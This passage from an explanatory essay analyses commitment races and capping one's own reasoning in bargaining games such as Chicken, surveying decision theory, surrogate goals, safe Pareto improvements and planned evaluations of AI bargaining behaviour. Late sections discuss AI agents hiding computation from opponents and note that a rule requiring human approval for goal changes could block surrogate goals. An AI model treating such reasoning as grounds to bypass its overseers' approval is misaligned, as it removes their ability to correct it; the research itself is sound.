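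It seems odd that weak commitments should make conflict unavoidable. Dutta's version helps to explain it. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a pie of 10, and each has a 40% chance of being stuck with whatever they demand. If only one of them is stuck, the other backs down and takes what is left. If neither is, both back down, and each gets what the other offered plus half of the remainder. Could they both simply ask for 5? If Bob does, Ann can ask for 7.5:

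| Who is stuck | Probability | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 16% | 0 |
| Only Ann | 24% | 7.5 |
| Only Bob | 24% | 5 |
| Neither | 36% | 6.25 |

She gets 5.25 on average, so she is better off taking the risk. Dutta proves that if q, the chance of being stuck, is below one half, every equilibrium involves some disagreement. For any q between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which the two sides fail to agree with probability q². If q is 40%, they fail to agree 16% of the time, and each gets 4.2 on average instead of 5.

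#### Commitments that might fail

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let each player attempt a commitment at a small cost. They repeatedly rule out any strategy that does worse than another whatever the opponent might still do. If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. One player gets the whole pie in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed with probability q < 1, only one outcome survives, in which both players demand everything and end up in conflict with probability q².

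To see why, suppose the pie is 10, an attempt to commit costs 0.1, and two uncommitted players split the pie evenly. Committing to 5 isn't worth the cost, because a player who waits would get at least as much against any demand. So the choice is between waiting and demanding everything.

Suppose first that attempts never fail. If Bob demands everything, Ann gets 0 by waiting and −0.1 by demanding everything too, so she waits and he takes the whole pie. In another equilibrium, each demands everything 98% of the time, so they clash in 96% of cases and each has an expected payoff of only 0.1.

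Now suppose that attempts to commit succeed 90% of the time. If Bob demands everything and Ann waits, she gets 5 when his attempt fails, which averages 0.5. If she also demands everything, she gets 10 when only his attempt fails and 5 when both fail, which averages 0.95 before subtracting the cost. So she no longer gives way. Bob reasons the same way, and they clash whenever both attempts succeed, which is 81% of the time. Here, the small chance that commitments will fail removes both of the peaceful outcomes, even though it might seem to make commitments safer.

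*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), an earlier paper on irrevocable commitments, concludes that the only workable alternative to damaging conflict is for one party to have much more authority than the other. This result depends on players being able to demand everything, because someone who gives in to such a demand gets nothing, which is no better than a clash. In Chicken, a driver who gives in loses 1 instead of the 10 lost in a crash, so each driver caps their reasoning only 11% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, instead of 98%.

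Capping one's reasoning also differs from the commitments in these models because it usually saves effort. Suppose a commitment to demand everything never failed, and raised the payoff of whoever made it by 0.1 instead of lowering it by 0.1. Ann and Bob would then each do better to commit regardless of what the other did, so they would always clash. In Chicken, the same 0.1 saving would raise the probability of capping only from 10.9% to 11.9%.

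#### Does a larger demand make the opponent more stubborn?

Dutta's results are less bleak when the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and the players learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. If they face the same cost, they never fail to agree in equilibrium. If Ann asks for more, she leaves less for Bob, so he has less reason to back down and his commitment is more likely to hold, which discourages large demands. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, by contrast, the chance that his commitment holds is the same however much she demands.

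In a 2011 draft of the same paper, Dutta questioned why a failed commitment should force a player to back down, as it does in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. If both commitments fail and Bob is backing down, Ann would rather stand firm.

While Bob's computation cap holds, his situation is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption than to Dutta's. He has stopped thinking, so he doesn't notice how little Ann has left him, and his stubbornness doesn't depend on her demand. This removes the main restraint on demands in Dutta's model. If the cap fails and Bob starts thinking after all, he can respond to what Ann is doing, which is closer to Dutta's assumption.

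A cap on reasoning may also wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random times and uncommitted players can make new ones. The players start with incompatible demands and agree once one of the commitments decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the agreement is. Two bargainers who have stopped thinking might therefore lose only time, provided that they start thinking again before anything irreversible happens, but drivers in Chicken don't have time to do this.

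#### How people commit

People seem to handle simultaneous commitments better than the theory suggests. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants played the ultimatum game over €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players could first simultaneously bind themselves to accept no less than some amount.

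Both sides mostly committed to an even split. Under the usual assumptions, the proposer should have waited, so that she could offer exactly what the responder had committed to and keep the rest. The responder should have expected this and committed to €10. In the later rounds, the two sides reached a deal almost every time, more often than in a version without commitments.

An even split of money is obvious to both sides, and if each commits to taking half, their demands are compatible. Chicken has no such compromise, since both swerving isn't an equilibrium. The machine-sharing example had two plausible compromises. The experiment is therefore encouraging mainly for conflicts in which both sides already agree on what is fair.

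Chlaß and Miettinen also mention an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders made the same sorts of commitments whether or not they could see the proposer's, so the risk of a collision apparently did not affect their choices.

### Opponents who reason alike

In the symmetric equilibrium, Ann treats Bob's decision to cap his reasoning as independent of hers. But if they reason in similar ways, whatever persuades her to cap her reasoning will probably persuade him too. Wei Dai raised this problem of correlated choices in his 2009 exchange with Yudkowsky, and recalled it in 2019 in response to Kokotajlo's essay.

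Suppose Bob makes the same choice as Ann with probability c, and the opposite choice otherwise. Using the payoffs from the table of capping and thinking, she expects

capping: (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c

thinking: −0.1c − (1 − c) = −1 + 0.9c.

Capping is better only if 11.9c is less than 2, which means c is below about 0.17. So she should cap only if she is at least 83% sure that Bob will do the opposite of what she does.

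It may be more natural to assume that most drivers think regardless of what Ann does, and that a fraction r are like her and make the same choice. Capping then gives her 1 − 11r on average. Thinking gives her −0.1, because every driver she meets will also be thinking. Capping is therefore worse than thinking if more than 10% of drivers are like her, even when all the others would give way.

Whether Ann should accept this reasoning depends on her decision theory:

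- Causal decision theory rejects it, because her choice doesn't cause Bob's. If she thinks he is less than 10.9% likely to cap, she caps.
- Evidential decision theory accepts it. Under this theory, an agent judges each action by what she would expect to happen if she learned that she had taken it. Learning that she had capped would make Ann expect that Bob had too.
- Timeless and updateless decision theory accept it if the correlation exists because Ann and Bob are running the same or a similar computation.

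These last two theories can disagree with evidential decision theory. Suppose something in the local water makes people reluctant to think, and both drivers have been drinking it. If Ann caps, that is some evidence that the water has a strong effect, which makes it more likely that Bob has capped too. An evidential agent would count this against capping, but a timeless agent wouldn't, because Bob's choice depends on the water and not on the computation that produces Ann's choice.

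If Ann and Bob are exact copies, their decision theory affects how much they lose. If Ann follows causal decision theory and is inclined to cap her reasoning, she will realise that Bob probably is too, which is a reason to think instead. But once she is inclined to think, Bob probably is too, which is a reason to cap. She can settle only on capping 10.9% of the time, and each copy then loses 0.198 on average. Copies that follow evidential or timeless decision theory would both think and lose at most 0.1. If they also recognised that they would make the same move in the game that follows, both would swerve and lose nothing.

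In a commitment race, such copies would wait for the same reason, since neither could expect to commit early while the other kept thinking. But agents that reason alike about when to commit can still commit to different things. Kokotajlo's two agents may have followed the same argument for committing early but chosen different bargaining solutions. If either had expected the other to follow that argument too, it would have had a reason to think longer before committing.

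Ann also has to estimate how similar Bob is to her. Studying his reasoning might reveal what he is going to do, so to keep the option of capping, she has to rely on what she knows about drivers in general. If she decides to think because most drivers are like her, a driver who isn't can exploit that. If he knows that she will think and then swerve for anyone who has capped, he caps and gets 1. To prevent this, she would need a policy under which he gains nothing by capping.

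## Policies that remove the reward for reasoning less

If Ann swerves for every driver who has capped his reasoning, a cap earns 1 for anyone who meets her. She could try to remove that reward by leaving stubborn drivers no better off than reasonable ones, but this works only if they know she will do so.

### Refusing some of the time

In a reply to Kokotajlo's essay, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races only happen between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In his example, two people are dividing $10, and he considers $5 each fair. If Bob demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Bob then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so he would have done slightly better by asking for $5.

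In general, if Bob's fair share is F and he demands a larger amount D, Ann should accept with a probability just under F/D. With $10 to divide, the averages come to almost exactly these amounts:

| Bob demands | Ann accepts | Bob gets | Ann gets | Ann would get by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% of the time | $5.00 | $3.33 | $4.00 |
| $9 | 56% of the time | $5.00 | $0.56 | $1.00 |

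The policy costs Ann 67 cents (a sixth of what she could have had) when Bob demands $6, and 44 cents (four ninths of what she could have had) when he demands $9.

Her answer depends only on the size of the demand, so Bob gains nothing by making the demand earlier or by being unable to think. She would give the same answer to a stone with "$6" written on it as to Bob demanding $6.

Ann could also deter Bob by refusing every demand above $5. But then she would get nothing whenever he made one, and he might do so by mistake or because he thinks $6 is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they would still reach a deal on a $6 demand five times out of six.

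How far below F/D she needs to go depends on other people. Suppose a tenth of responders accept anything, and Bob can't tell who they are. If the others accept a $9 demand with probability a, it earns him an average of

9 × 0.1 + 9a × 0.9,

which is below $5 only if a is below about 51%, instead of 56%. If more than five ninths of responders accept anything, the rest can't deter him even by always refusing.

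The same idea works in Chicken. Suppose Bob has visibly capped his reasoning and is going straight. If Ann goes straight with probability p, their expected payoffs are

Bob: (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

Ann: −(1 − p) − 10p = −1 − 9p.

When p is 0.1, Bob gets −0.1, the same as he would expect in ordinary Chicken, so his cap gains him nothing. Ann gets −1.9, compared with −1 if she had swerved, and she takes this loss every time she meets a capped driver.

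Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many drivers her policy deters. If she always swerves, every driver has a reason to cap, and she gets −1. Suppose she instead goes straight against capped drivers slightly more than one time in ten, and a fraction e of drivers cap anyway. She then gets about

−0.1(1 − e) − 1.9e = −0.1 − 1.8e,

which is better than −1 as long as e is below one half. If she went straight against every capped driver, she would get −0.1 − 9.9e, which is better than −1 only if e is below 1/11. The milder policy therefore makes sense even when a large minority of drivers are beyond persuasion.

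Ann's policy can only deter a driver who thinks about how others will respond before he caps his reasoning. Someone who stops thinking sooner won't know about it. Ann also has to carry it out, which means accepting a 10% chance of a crash when the other driver can no longer change course. Parfit's objection to the threat-ignorer therefore applies to her too, although she takes a tenth of the risk.

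### When the other side has its own idea of fairness

Yudkowsky's rule starts from a fair share, and Bob may sincerely disagree with Ann about what share is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky had considered this problem for two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

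Suppose Bob will cooperate in three rounds only if Ann lets him defect in the fourth, which would give her 9 and him 14. Ann would gain 1 by agreeing, but then nobody who can read her code would offer her 12. Suppose instead that Bob honestly thinks 11 for her and 13 for him is fair. If she accepts that, other players have a reason to adopt similar ideas of fairness. But she can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because he gets less than the 12 he would have got by sharing her idea of fairness, and both still do better than 8. Her principle is to accept a deal that is unfair to her only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited.

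A commenter suggested a less wasteful method, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for them. If Ann thinks $5 each is fair, and Bob thinks he should have $6 and she should have $4, then he gets $5, she gets $4 and they lose only $1. But Bob's opinion now affects only Ann's share. As another commenter pointed out, he could insist, at no loss to himself, that she deserves nothing, so there has to be at least a small penalty for disagreement.

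Yudkowsky's rule can be very wasteful if the players disagree a lot. Suppose each thinks their own fair share of the $10 is $6. If Bob demands $6, Ann thinks he deserves $4 and accepts two times out of three. If each instead thinks their fair share is $9 and Bob demands that much, she accepts only one time in nine.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, described the trade-off between responding to facts and resisting manipulation. In the discussion that followed, he asked why Ann's attachment to her idea of fairness should persuade Bob in advance. Bob might go further and punish anyone whose idea of fairness isn't close enough to his. Each would then be trying to change the other's standard by penalizing disagreement.

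Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on conflict between AI systems, objected that the rule deters only opponents who adjust to it. Bob may refuse to adjust for the same reason Ann does, since a player known to compromise with firm opponents loses bargaining power. A later defender of the rule argued that it isn't rational to threaten someone who uses it. DiGiovanni answered that this is true only if Bob knows that Ann uses it. If Bob committed when he thought she would probably follow some other policy, his commitment could have been a reasonable bet that he lost.

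Kokotajlo replied to DiGiovanni that nobody can exploit an agent who never gives in, because exploitation means the exploiter benefits. DiGiovanni agreed, but thought this was trivially true. Ann may be impossible to exploit and still end up in a terrible crash. He expects such commitments to be rare, because a player would probably need to have very little to lose.

Yudkowsky's rule limits the damage such an opponent can do. He says he isn't locked into conflict with someone who demands $6, since he usually agrees, and he doesn't look for ways to hurt the other side in return. The rule works well when the demand is close to what he considers fair, but much less well when the other side wants almost everything.

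Dai doubts that anyone has a solution even in theory. He has thought about the problem since 2009, and says that he and others seem to have got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in the ultimatum game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into even an informal decision theory. It is obvious in that game what counts as making or refusing a demand, but a general theory would have to define both for any situation, and define fairness too. Dai thinks the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading along the way.

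Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic problem here that he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

Kokotajlo suspects that no simple theory will be enough, and suggests looking at other kinds of agents. One would maximise its expected payoff but refuse any action that its own classifier labelled as letting someone exploit it. An opponent who could simulate the agent might search for a deal that exploits it without triggering the classifier. Kokotajlo thinks the classifier could also label any result of such a search as exploitation, but that only works if the agent knows about the search.

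### Postponing only some thoughts

Demski's method of choosing a policy early had a single stopping time for all thinking. Kokotajlo instead suggested postponing only thoughts about particular hostile agents. The agent would keep learning about the world and about bargaining in general, but would study those agents only after adopting a bargaining policy it had good reason to trust.

In the ten-day example from the previous section, Ann committed on day 1 because Bob would otherwise have committed on day 2. If she won't look at what he has done until she has chosen her own policy, he gains no advantage by committing on day 2. She can keep thinking until day 10, when they have 40 to divide instead of 4.

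But postponing these thoughts doesn't stop the players from asking for too much. If each demands 30 on day 10 without having looked at the other, there is no deal. They have to use the extra days to arrive at compatible demands. Kokotajlo hopes history can help. People in many cultures have lived with binding oaths and promises, and there is some record of which ideas of fairness let different groups cooperate without encouraging bullies.

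The policy also requires Ann to separate studying bargaining in general from studying Bob, but a general study will include what players like Bob tend to demand. If she learns that nearly everyone who studies bargaining decides to go straight, she hardly needs to think about Bob in particular. Kokotajlo expects the cap to work only if agents adopt it before they learn much about each other. Bob also has to know about the cap. If he thinks Ann is studying him, he still has a reason to commit early, and she will discover his commitment too late for either of them to change course.

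### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* advises players not to simulate each other until they have committed themselves. Its only other deadline is that a player should commit before her deliberation becomes too long for the other side to simulate to find out what she decided.

The post's example is a pie that two players divide by committing to a share before either looks. If each claims 49%, both are satisfied and there is a little left over, which they can share out under a backup rule. If each claims 51%, they carry out the punishments they have committed to:

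- Each first destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, which is all that a claim of 51% leaves.
- Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which their own share falls short of 51%.

Each punishment reduces a share and so triggers a further punishment, but the amounts get smaller. If x is what each finally keeps,

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x = 47.

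The players lose 6% of the pie because their claims overlap by 2%. Under the same method, larger overlaps lead to much larger losses. If each player claims 60%, each gets only 20%. The post predicts that highly intelligent players will make claims that nearly match, and Kokotajlo hopes the same of players who postpone thinking about each other.

The second punishment discourages greedy claims. If Ann only destroyed whatever Bob took above 49%, he could claim 70% in the hope that she had asked for 30%. He would get 70% if she had and still get 49% if she hadn't, so he would lose nothing by trying.

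The possibly fatal flaw described earlier applies here too. If Bob fixed his claim at 70% before he could know how Ann responds to such claims, she does better by accepting 30% than by starting a round of punishments. This gives her a reason to make an exception for him, which could restart the race. The writer now claims only that the punishment rule might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster, and no longer claims that it is easy to resist influence by not simulating the other side.

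A commenter thought that Ann shouldn't make the exception, because refusing to deal with a rock punishes the earlier decision to turn someone into a rock, even though the rock itself can't respond. If most rocks that make demands used to be unfair bargainers, players will learn to distrust all rocks. The writer found this plausible, but saw that it requires Ann's policy to influence people who were too simple to simulate her. Her policy might influence them if both sides' decisions come from the same simple pieces of reasoning, but that is a lot to assume about a driver who limited his reasoning specifically to avoid thinking about her.

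### Possibilities that one hadn't considered

A player who chooses her policy early may have overlooked something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes such unawareness from uncertainty. Ann is uncertain about obstinate drivers if she gives some probability to meeting one, and unaware of them if the idea has never occurred to her.

The post has a version of Chicken in which a normal driver predicts Ann perfectly and chooses his best response, while a "crazy" driver always goes straight. Winning is worth 0 instead of 1, and otherwise the relevant payoffs are the same as before. Suppose Ann knows about both sorts and gives probability p to a crazy driver. If she always goes straight, she gets −10p on average. If she swerves whenever the other driver goes straight, the normal driver goes straight as well, and she gets −1. She should therefore hold firm if p is below 1/10. (If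 winning were worth 1, the threshold would be 2/11.)

Now suppose she adopts the policy of always going straight before it has occurred to her that crazy drivers exist. A car keeps coming at her, and for the first time she thinks of them. What she does next depends on what sort of agent she is:

- A closed-minded updateless agent disregards the new idea, keeps to her policy and crashes.
- An agent who simply responds to what she sees swerves.
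- An open-minded updateless agent asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, if she had thought of them. She doesn't count the approaching car as evidence that this driver is crazy. She swerves if her answer is above 1/10 and goes straight if it is below.

The open-minded agent can correct an oversight without giving in to every stubborn driver. But if her answer is above 1/10, a normal driver can take advantage of her. He goes straight to make her think of crazy drivers, and she swerves. She gets −1, when her original policy would have got her 0 against him.

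The post also defines an agent who revises her policy except when someone could exploit the revision. In this game, she never revises it and crashes into every crazy driver she meets. The post favors the open-minded agent, although others can sometimes exploit her.

Kokotajlo objected that commitment races would continue, with players now rushing to do strange things that the others hadn't thought of. A defender of the approach replied that Ann is no worse off than if she had always known about crazy drivers, since she would have wanted to swerve then too. Other players can profit only by making her aware of something she would have wanted to know. The approach does leave fewer ways to exploit her, because once she has thought of a tactic, seeing someone use it no longer changes her policy.

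The approach doesn't explain how Ann should choose starting probabilities for new possibilities, and it doesn't deal in detail with logical facts. Once she has worked out what Bob's program does, it is unclear what probability she "should have" given that result beforehand. Demski has since defended the general idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024).

### Commitments with a mandatory delay

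In the boomerang protocol, a steering wheel comes back after the driver has thrown it out, which gives her one last chance to catch it. The proposal needs a public register of commitments that everyone trusts, such as a blockchain or an international body. It has three basic rules:

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, such as one minute, and its maker can withdraw it at the end.
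- Before the delay is over, the maker files a final decision in a coded form that nobody else can read until afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
- A final decision can depend on someone else's only if the other person's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose Ann registers a commitment to go straight, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Without the protocol, these commitments would make them crash. The protocol gives both drivers a minute to see what has happened. Because Bob came second, he can file the decision "I withdraw unless Ann withdraws". Ann isn't allowed to make her decision depend on his. Both drivers know who was first and that only the second has this safe option, so they both expect Bob to use it.

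The secrecy rule prevents another race. If Ann could prove after ten seconds that she wasn't going to withdraw, both drivers would hurry to prove it first.

A fourth rule lets the first driver's decision depend on the second's if both agree to this. They can use it to find a better outcome than their hasty commitments would produce. For example, both might stop, with Bob publicly declaring Ann the braver driver and paying her a small amount.

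The protocol can't force Bob to back down. He might keep his commitment in the hope that Ann is too frightened to keep hers, or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Ann might get around the secrecy rule by announcing her decision and paying a reliable third party to encode and file it. Everybody would then believe her commitment, but nobody else could cancel it. A critic pointed out that any way of revoking a commitment reduces its value. A driver who expects to commit first would rather throw out an ordinary steering wheel, so the register has to be more convenient or more credible than the alternatives. Getting people to adopt the protocol is probably the biggest challenge, according to the proposal.

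Computation caps leave an even bigger gap. A driver who stops thinking hasn't registered anything, so there is no delay and nothing for him to withdraw. He may not read the register either, and then he won't find out that Ann was first.

### Programs that read each other

If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each can make its choice depend directly on the other's. But if each simulated the other, neither would finish. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of simulation. Its basic program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

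It may seem that two such programs would each wait for the other, but they cooperate. Let S be the statement that both cooperate:

1. If there is a proof of S, both programs find it and cooperate, so S is true.
2. The programs' own axioms are enough to prove step 1.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
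4. So there is a proof of S. Both programs find it, provided they search for long enough, and both cooperate.

A program that always defects gains nothing from this, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious agreement for programs to look for. In Chicken, they could agree to let a coin toss decide who goes straight, which gives each of them (1 − 1)/2 = 0 on average. But if one program looks for a fair coin and the other for one biased in its own favour, as might happen, they wouldn't reach an agreement.

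One participant in the discussion of Soto's essay proposed a fallback for when the programs can't agree. Ann's program would then hold Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would have got under her idea of a good agreement, and otherwise do the best it can for her. In Chicken with a fair coin, it would go straight against a stubborn program slightly more than one time in eleven. This is Yudkowsky's rule again, so it also depends on how far apart Ann's and Bob's ideas of fairness are.

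Soto replied that looking for an agreement requires Ann's program to think about Bob's, which a player in a commitment race may be afraid to do. If each thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate, both look and reach an agreement. If either thinks looking is too dangerous, there is no agreement to find. He still considers this approach one of the more promising ways for players to coordinate.

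A program that has capped its reasoning can't take part in such an agreement, because it doesn't examine its opponent. The cap therefore gains it nothing, as long as Ann's program carries out the fallback against it.

### Making collisions cheaper

Players might also accept that commitments will sometimes clash and try to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how players bargain that makes every player better off, or at least no worse off, whatever strategies they started with. It is "safe" because the players don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

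The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, gives a short history of the idea in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld later developed a more formal and general theory. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

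A surrogate goal is something harmless that a player makes herself care about so that opponents threaten it instead of what she really values. Suppose Bob might threaten to burn down Ann's house. She makes herself as willing to pay to protect a worthless shed as to protect the house. If the shed is slightly easier for him to burn, he threatens the shed. He gains as much from the threat as before, so he has no reason to object, but if she refuses and he carries it out, she loses only the shed.

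Chicken shows why the players must go on bargaining as if nothing had changed. Suppose Ann and Bob send robots to drive for them, and fit brakes that reduce the loss from a collision from 10 to 2:

| How the robots drive | Chance that each goes straight | Each owner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No brakes | 10% | −0.1 |
| With brakes, but as if a collision still cost 10 | 10% | −0.02 |
| With brakes, taking them into account | 50% | −0.5 |

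In the last row, the brakes make both sides worse off because the robots take more risks. The middle row is a safe Pareto improvement, and it requires the owners to make the robots ignore the brakes.

Another method is renegotiation. Each player submits a program that makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, players would each choose a version in which nobody does worse than by giving in completely. For example, if Ann and Bob both demand 6 out of 10, each gets at least the 4 that the other's demand left.

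This creates the same temptation as the pie without the second punishment. If Ann is sure of getting 4 after a clash, she may as well demand 9 in case Bob has asked for only 1. So Bob will agree to renegotiate only if doing so doesn't make her demand more.

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni considers two ways to make this condition precise. The first requires that Ann's demand not depend on whether Bob takes part in the improvement, and the second that it not depend on whether she expects him to. DiGiovanni hasn't settled which of them Bob would insist on. The second would be harder to arrange, because Ann might have to choose her demand without letting the prospect of a less harmful conflict affect it.

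The agenda is mainly about how AI systems or their developers might accidentally make such improvements impossible. For example, developers might adopt the seemingly sensible rule that an AI can't change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. Two AIs that couldn't yet check what the other had done might also each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource.

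DiGiovanni plans to test current models for clear mistakes of this sort, to study the conditions under which players would accept an improvement, and to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that people at a February workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of unambiguously bad behaviour. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to run the tests.

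One reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but says they or their overseers might first make a commitment that rules it out. He also grants that tests of current models may reveal little about later ones.

Safe Pareto improvements of this kind don't remove the reward for reasoning less, because they are designed to leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. If Bob caps his reasoning and Ann swerves, Bob still gets 1. The brakes only help when both drivers go straight, and both have to install them beforehand. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may only work if a player adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so a driver who caps his reasoning too early could miss the chance to adopt one.

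He might not have time to find an improvement anyway. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rely on commitments the other side can check afterwards. For some cases they give efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, but they prove that in others the problem is computationally hard.

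## Would artificial agents cap their own deliberation?

A driver who caps her reasoning too early may crash, and she may also miss an arrangement that would have suited both sides. So an agent that is able to cap its own reasoning has a good reason to do so only under fairly demanding conditions:

- The opponent sees the cap before making his own choice.
- He responds by giving way.
- He probably hasn't bound himself already.
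- The cap holds for as long as the agent might be tempted to give in.
- The thinking it rules out would have been worth little elsewhere.

### How good the odds have to be

The Chicken payoffs give a rough idea of how likely it has to be that Bob is free to respond, notices the cap and yields. (The figures here are an original calculation and don't come from any published work.) Let f be the probability that Bob is still free when Ann caps her reasoning and goes straight. Let v be the probability that a free Bob sees the cap in time and swerves. There are three cases:

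- Bob is free, sees the cap and swerves. Ann gets +1.
- Bob is free but doesn't notice the cap. He plays ordinary Chicken and goes straight one time in ten, so Ann gets −0.1 on average.
- Bob is bound to go straight. They crash, and Ann gets −10.

Her expected payoff from capping is therefore

f[v − 0.1(1 − v)] − 10(1 − f).

If she had kept thinking, she would have got −0.1 on average against a free Bob. She would have recognised a bound one and swerved, losing 1. That gives her

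−0.1f − (1 − f).

If a free Bob always sees the cap and swerves, capping is better only when f is above 9/10.1, or about 0.89. If f is 0.95, v has to be at least about 0.43:

| Chance that Bob is free | How often a free Bob has to see the cap and swerve |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 90% | 91% |
| Below 89% | Capping never pays |

Ann also gets about −0.1 against a Bob who notices the cap but uses Yudkowsky's probabilistic refusal, so he counts as a Bob who doesn't notice.

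The payoffs in the table rest on a favorable assumption about what Bob does when he misses the cap. If he instead assumes that Ann is watching him and will adapt, he goes straight whenever he misses it. Capping then gives her −10 in those cases, while thinking gives her −1 against everyone. She should therefore cap only if the chance that Bob is free, sees the cap and swerves is above 9/11. With f at 0.95, a free Bob has to see it and swerve about 86% of the time, twice as often as before.

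A worse crash also makes caps harder to justify. If each driver lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, even a cap that every free driver saw and yielded to would benefit the capped driver only if at least 99% of drivers were free.

The cap can work without being certain to hold, because Bob swerves if he thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that Ann will go straight whatever he does. The value of the thinking she gives up matters more. With f at 0.95 and a cap that always works on a free Bob, capping improves Ann's expected payoff by about 0.6. If it works only half the time, the improvement is about 0.07, so she shouldn't give up much useful thinking for it. She would lose less with a selective cap than with a general one.

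Ann also has to estimate f without studying Bob. If most drivers run on similar software, the same reasons that lead her to cap her reasoning may already have led them to cap theirs.

### Showing that one hasn't done a calculation

Bob could see that Ann's steering wheel was gone, but if Ann is a program, he has to establish that she hasn't done a certain calculation and won't do it in the next few seconds. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* remarked that an agent who makes herself dumber to get a rock's advantage in Chicken faces the same problems as if she bound herself in any other way. The reply was that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. Ann does have something to lose, so Bob has to check more about her than he would about a rock.

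An artificial agent could let its opponent read its source code. Open-source game theory studies games between programs that read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play by writing strategies in Python. Some of these strategies parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. An artificial opponent could therefore plausibly notice a cap on deliberation and respond to it.

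Agents that can see each other's code may still not read it reliably. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other. Analysing an opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. An opponent who ignored Ann's code would never see her cap, and she would crash into him if he went straight.

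Real AI systems are usually less open than this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes full transparency, whereas in practice one agent may be able to question another without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It may know only that they come from the same company. Even if Bob can read all the code Ann shows him, he has to be sure that this code is driving the car and that no line in it queries a hidden copy of Ann for advice.

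The company whose computers Ann runs on could instead certify how much computing time she has used. If tracing Bob's program takes an hour and the meter shows one minute, she hasn't traced it on that machine. But she may have traced it on a different machine, or last week. The meter also doesn't record what she was computing, and a minute is enough to trace a program that always goes straight.

Language models make a third method possible. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can limit its length, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a simple way to enforce such a limit, by inserting the marker that ends the model's reasoning as soon as it reaches the limit. But somebody can run the model again with a higher limit. And if the model learned in training that a driver should swerve for someone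 who is going straight, it may reach that conclusion without any written reasoning.

The same work gives some idea of how much a cap would hurt an agent's performance. On mathematics problems, the two models tested stopped benefiting from extra reasoning after about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on the hardest. Beyond 12,000 tokens, more reasoning made the results worse. A cap above that level would therefore not hurt performance on such problems, but it would still let Ann think far longer than she needs to notice that Bob isn't swerving. A cap low enough to affect how she plays Chicken might make her much worse at other tasks.

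A short deadline prevents Ann from redoing the calculation later, which a meter or a budget can't do by itself. But she can evade it by preparing in advance or running many calculations in parallel. Bob also needs time to see the cap and respond, and a deadline short enough to stop her thinking may not leave him enough.

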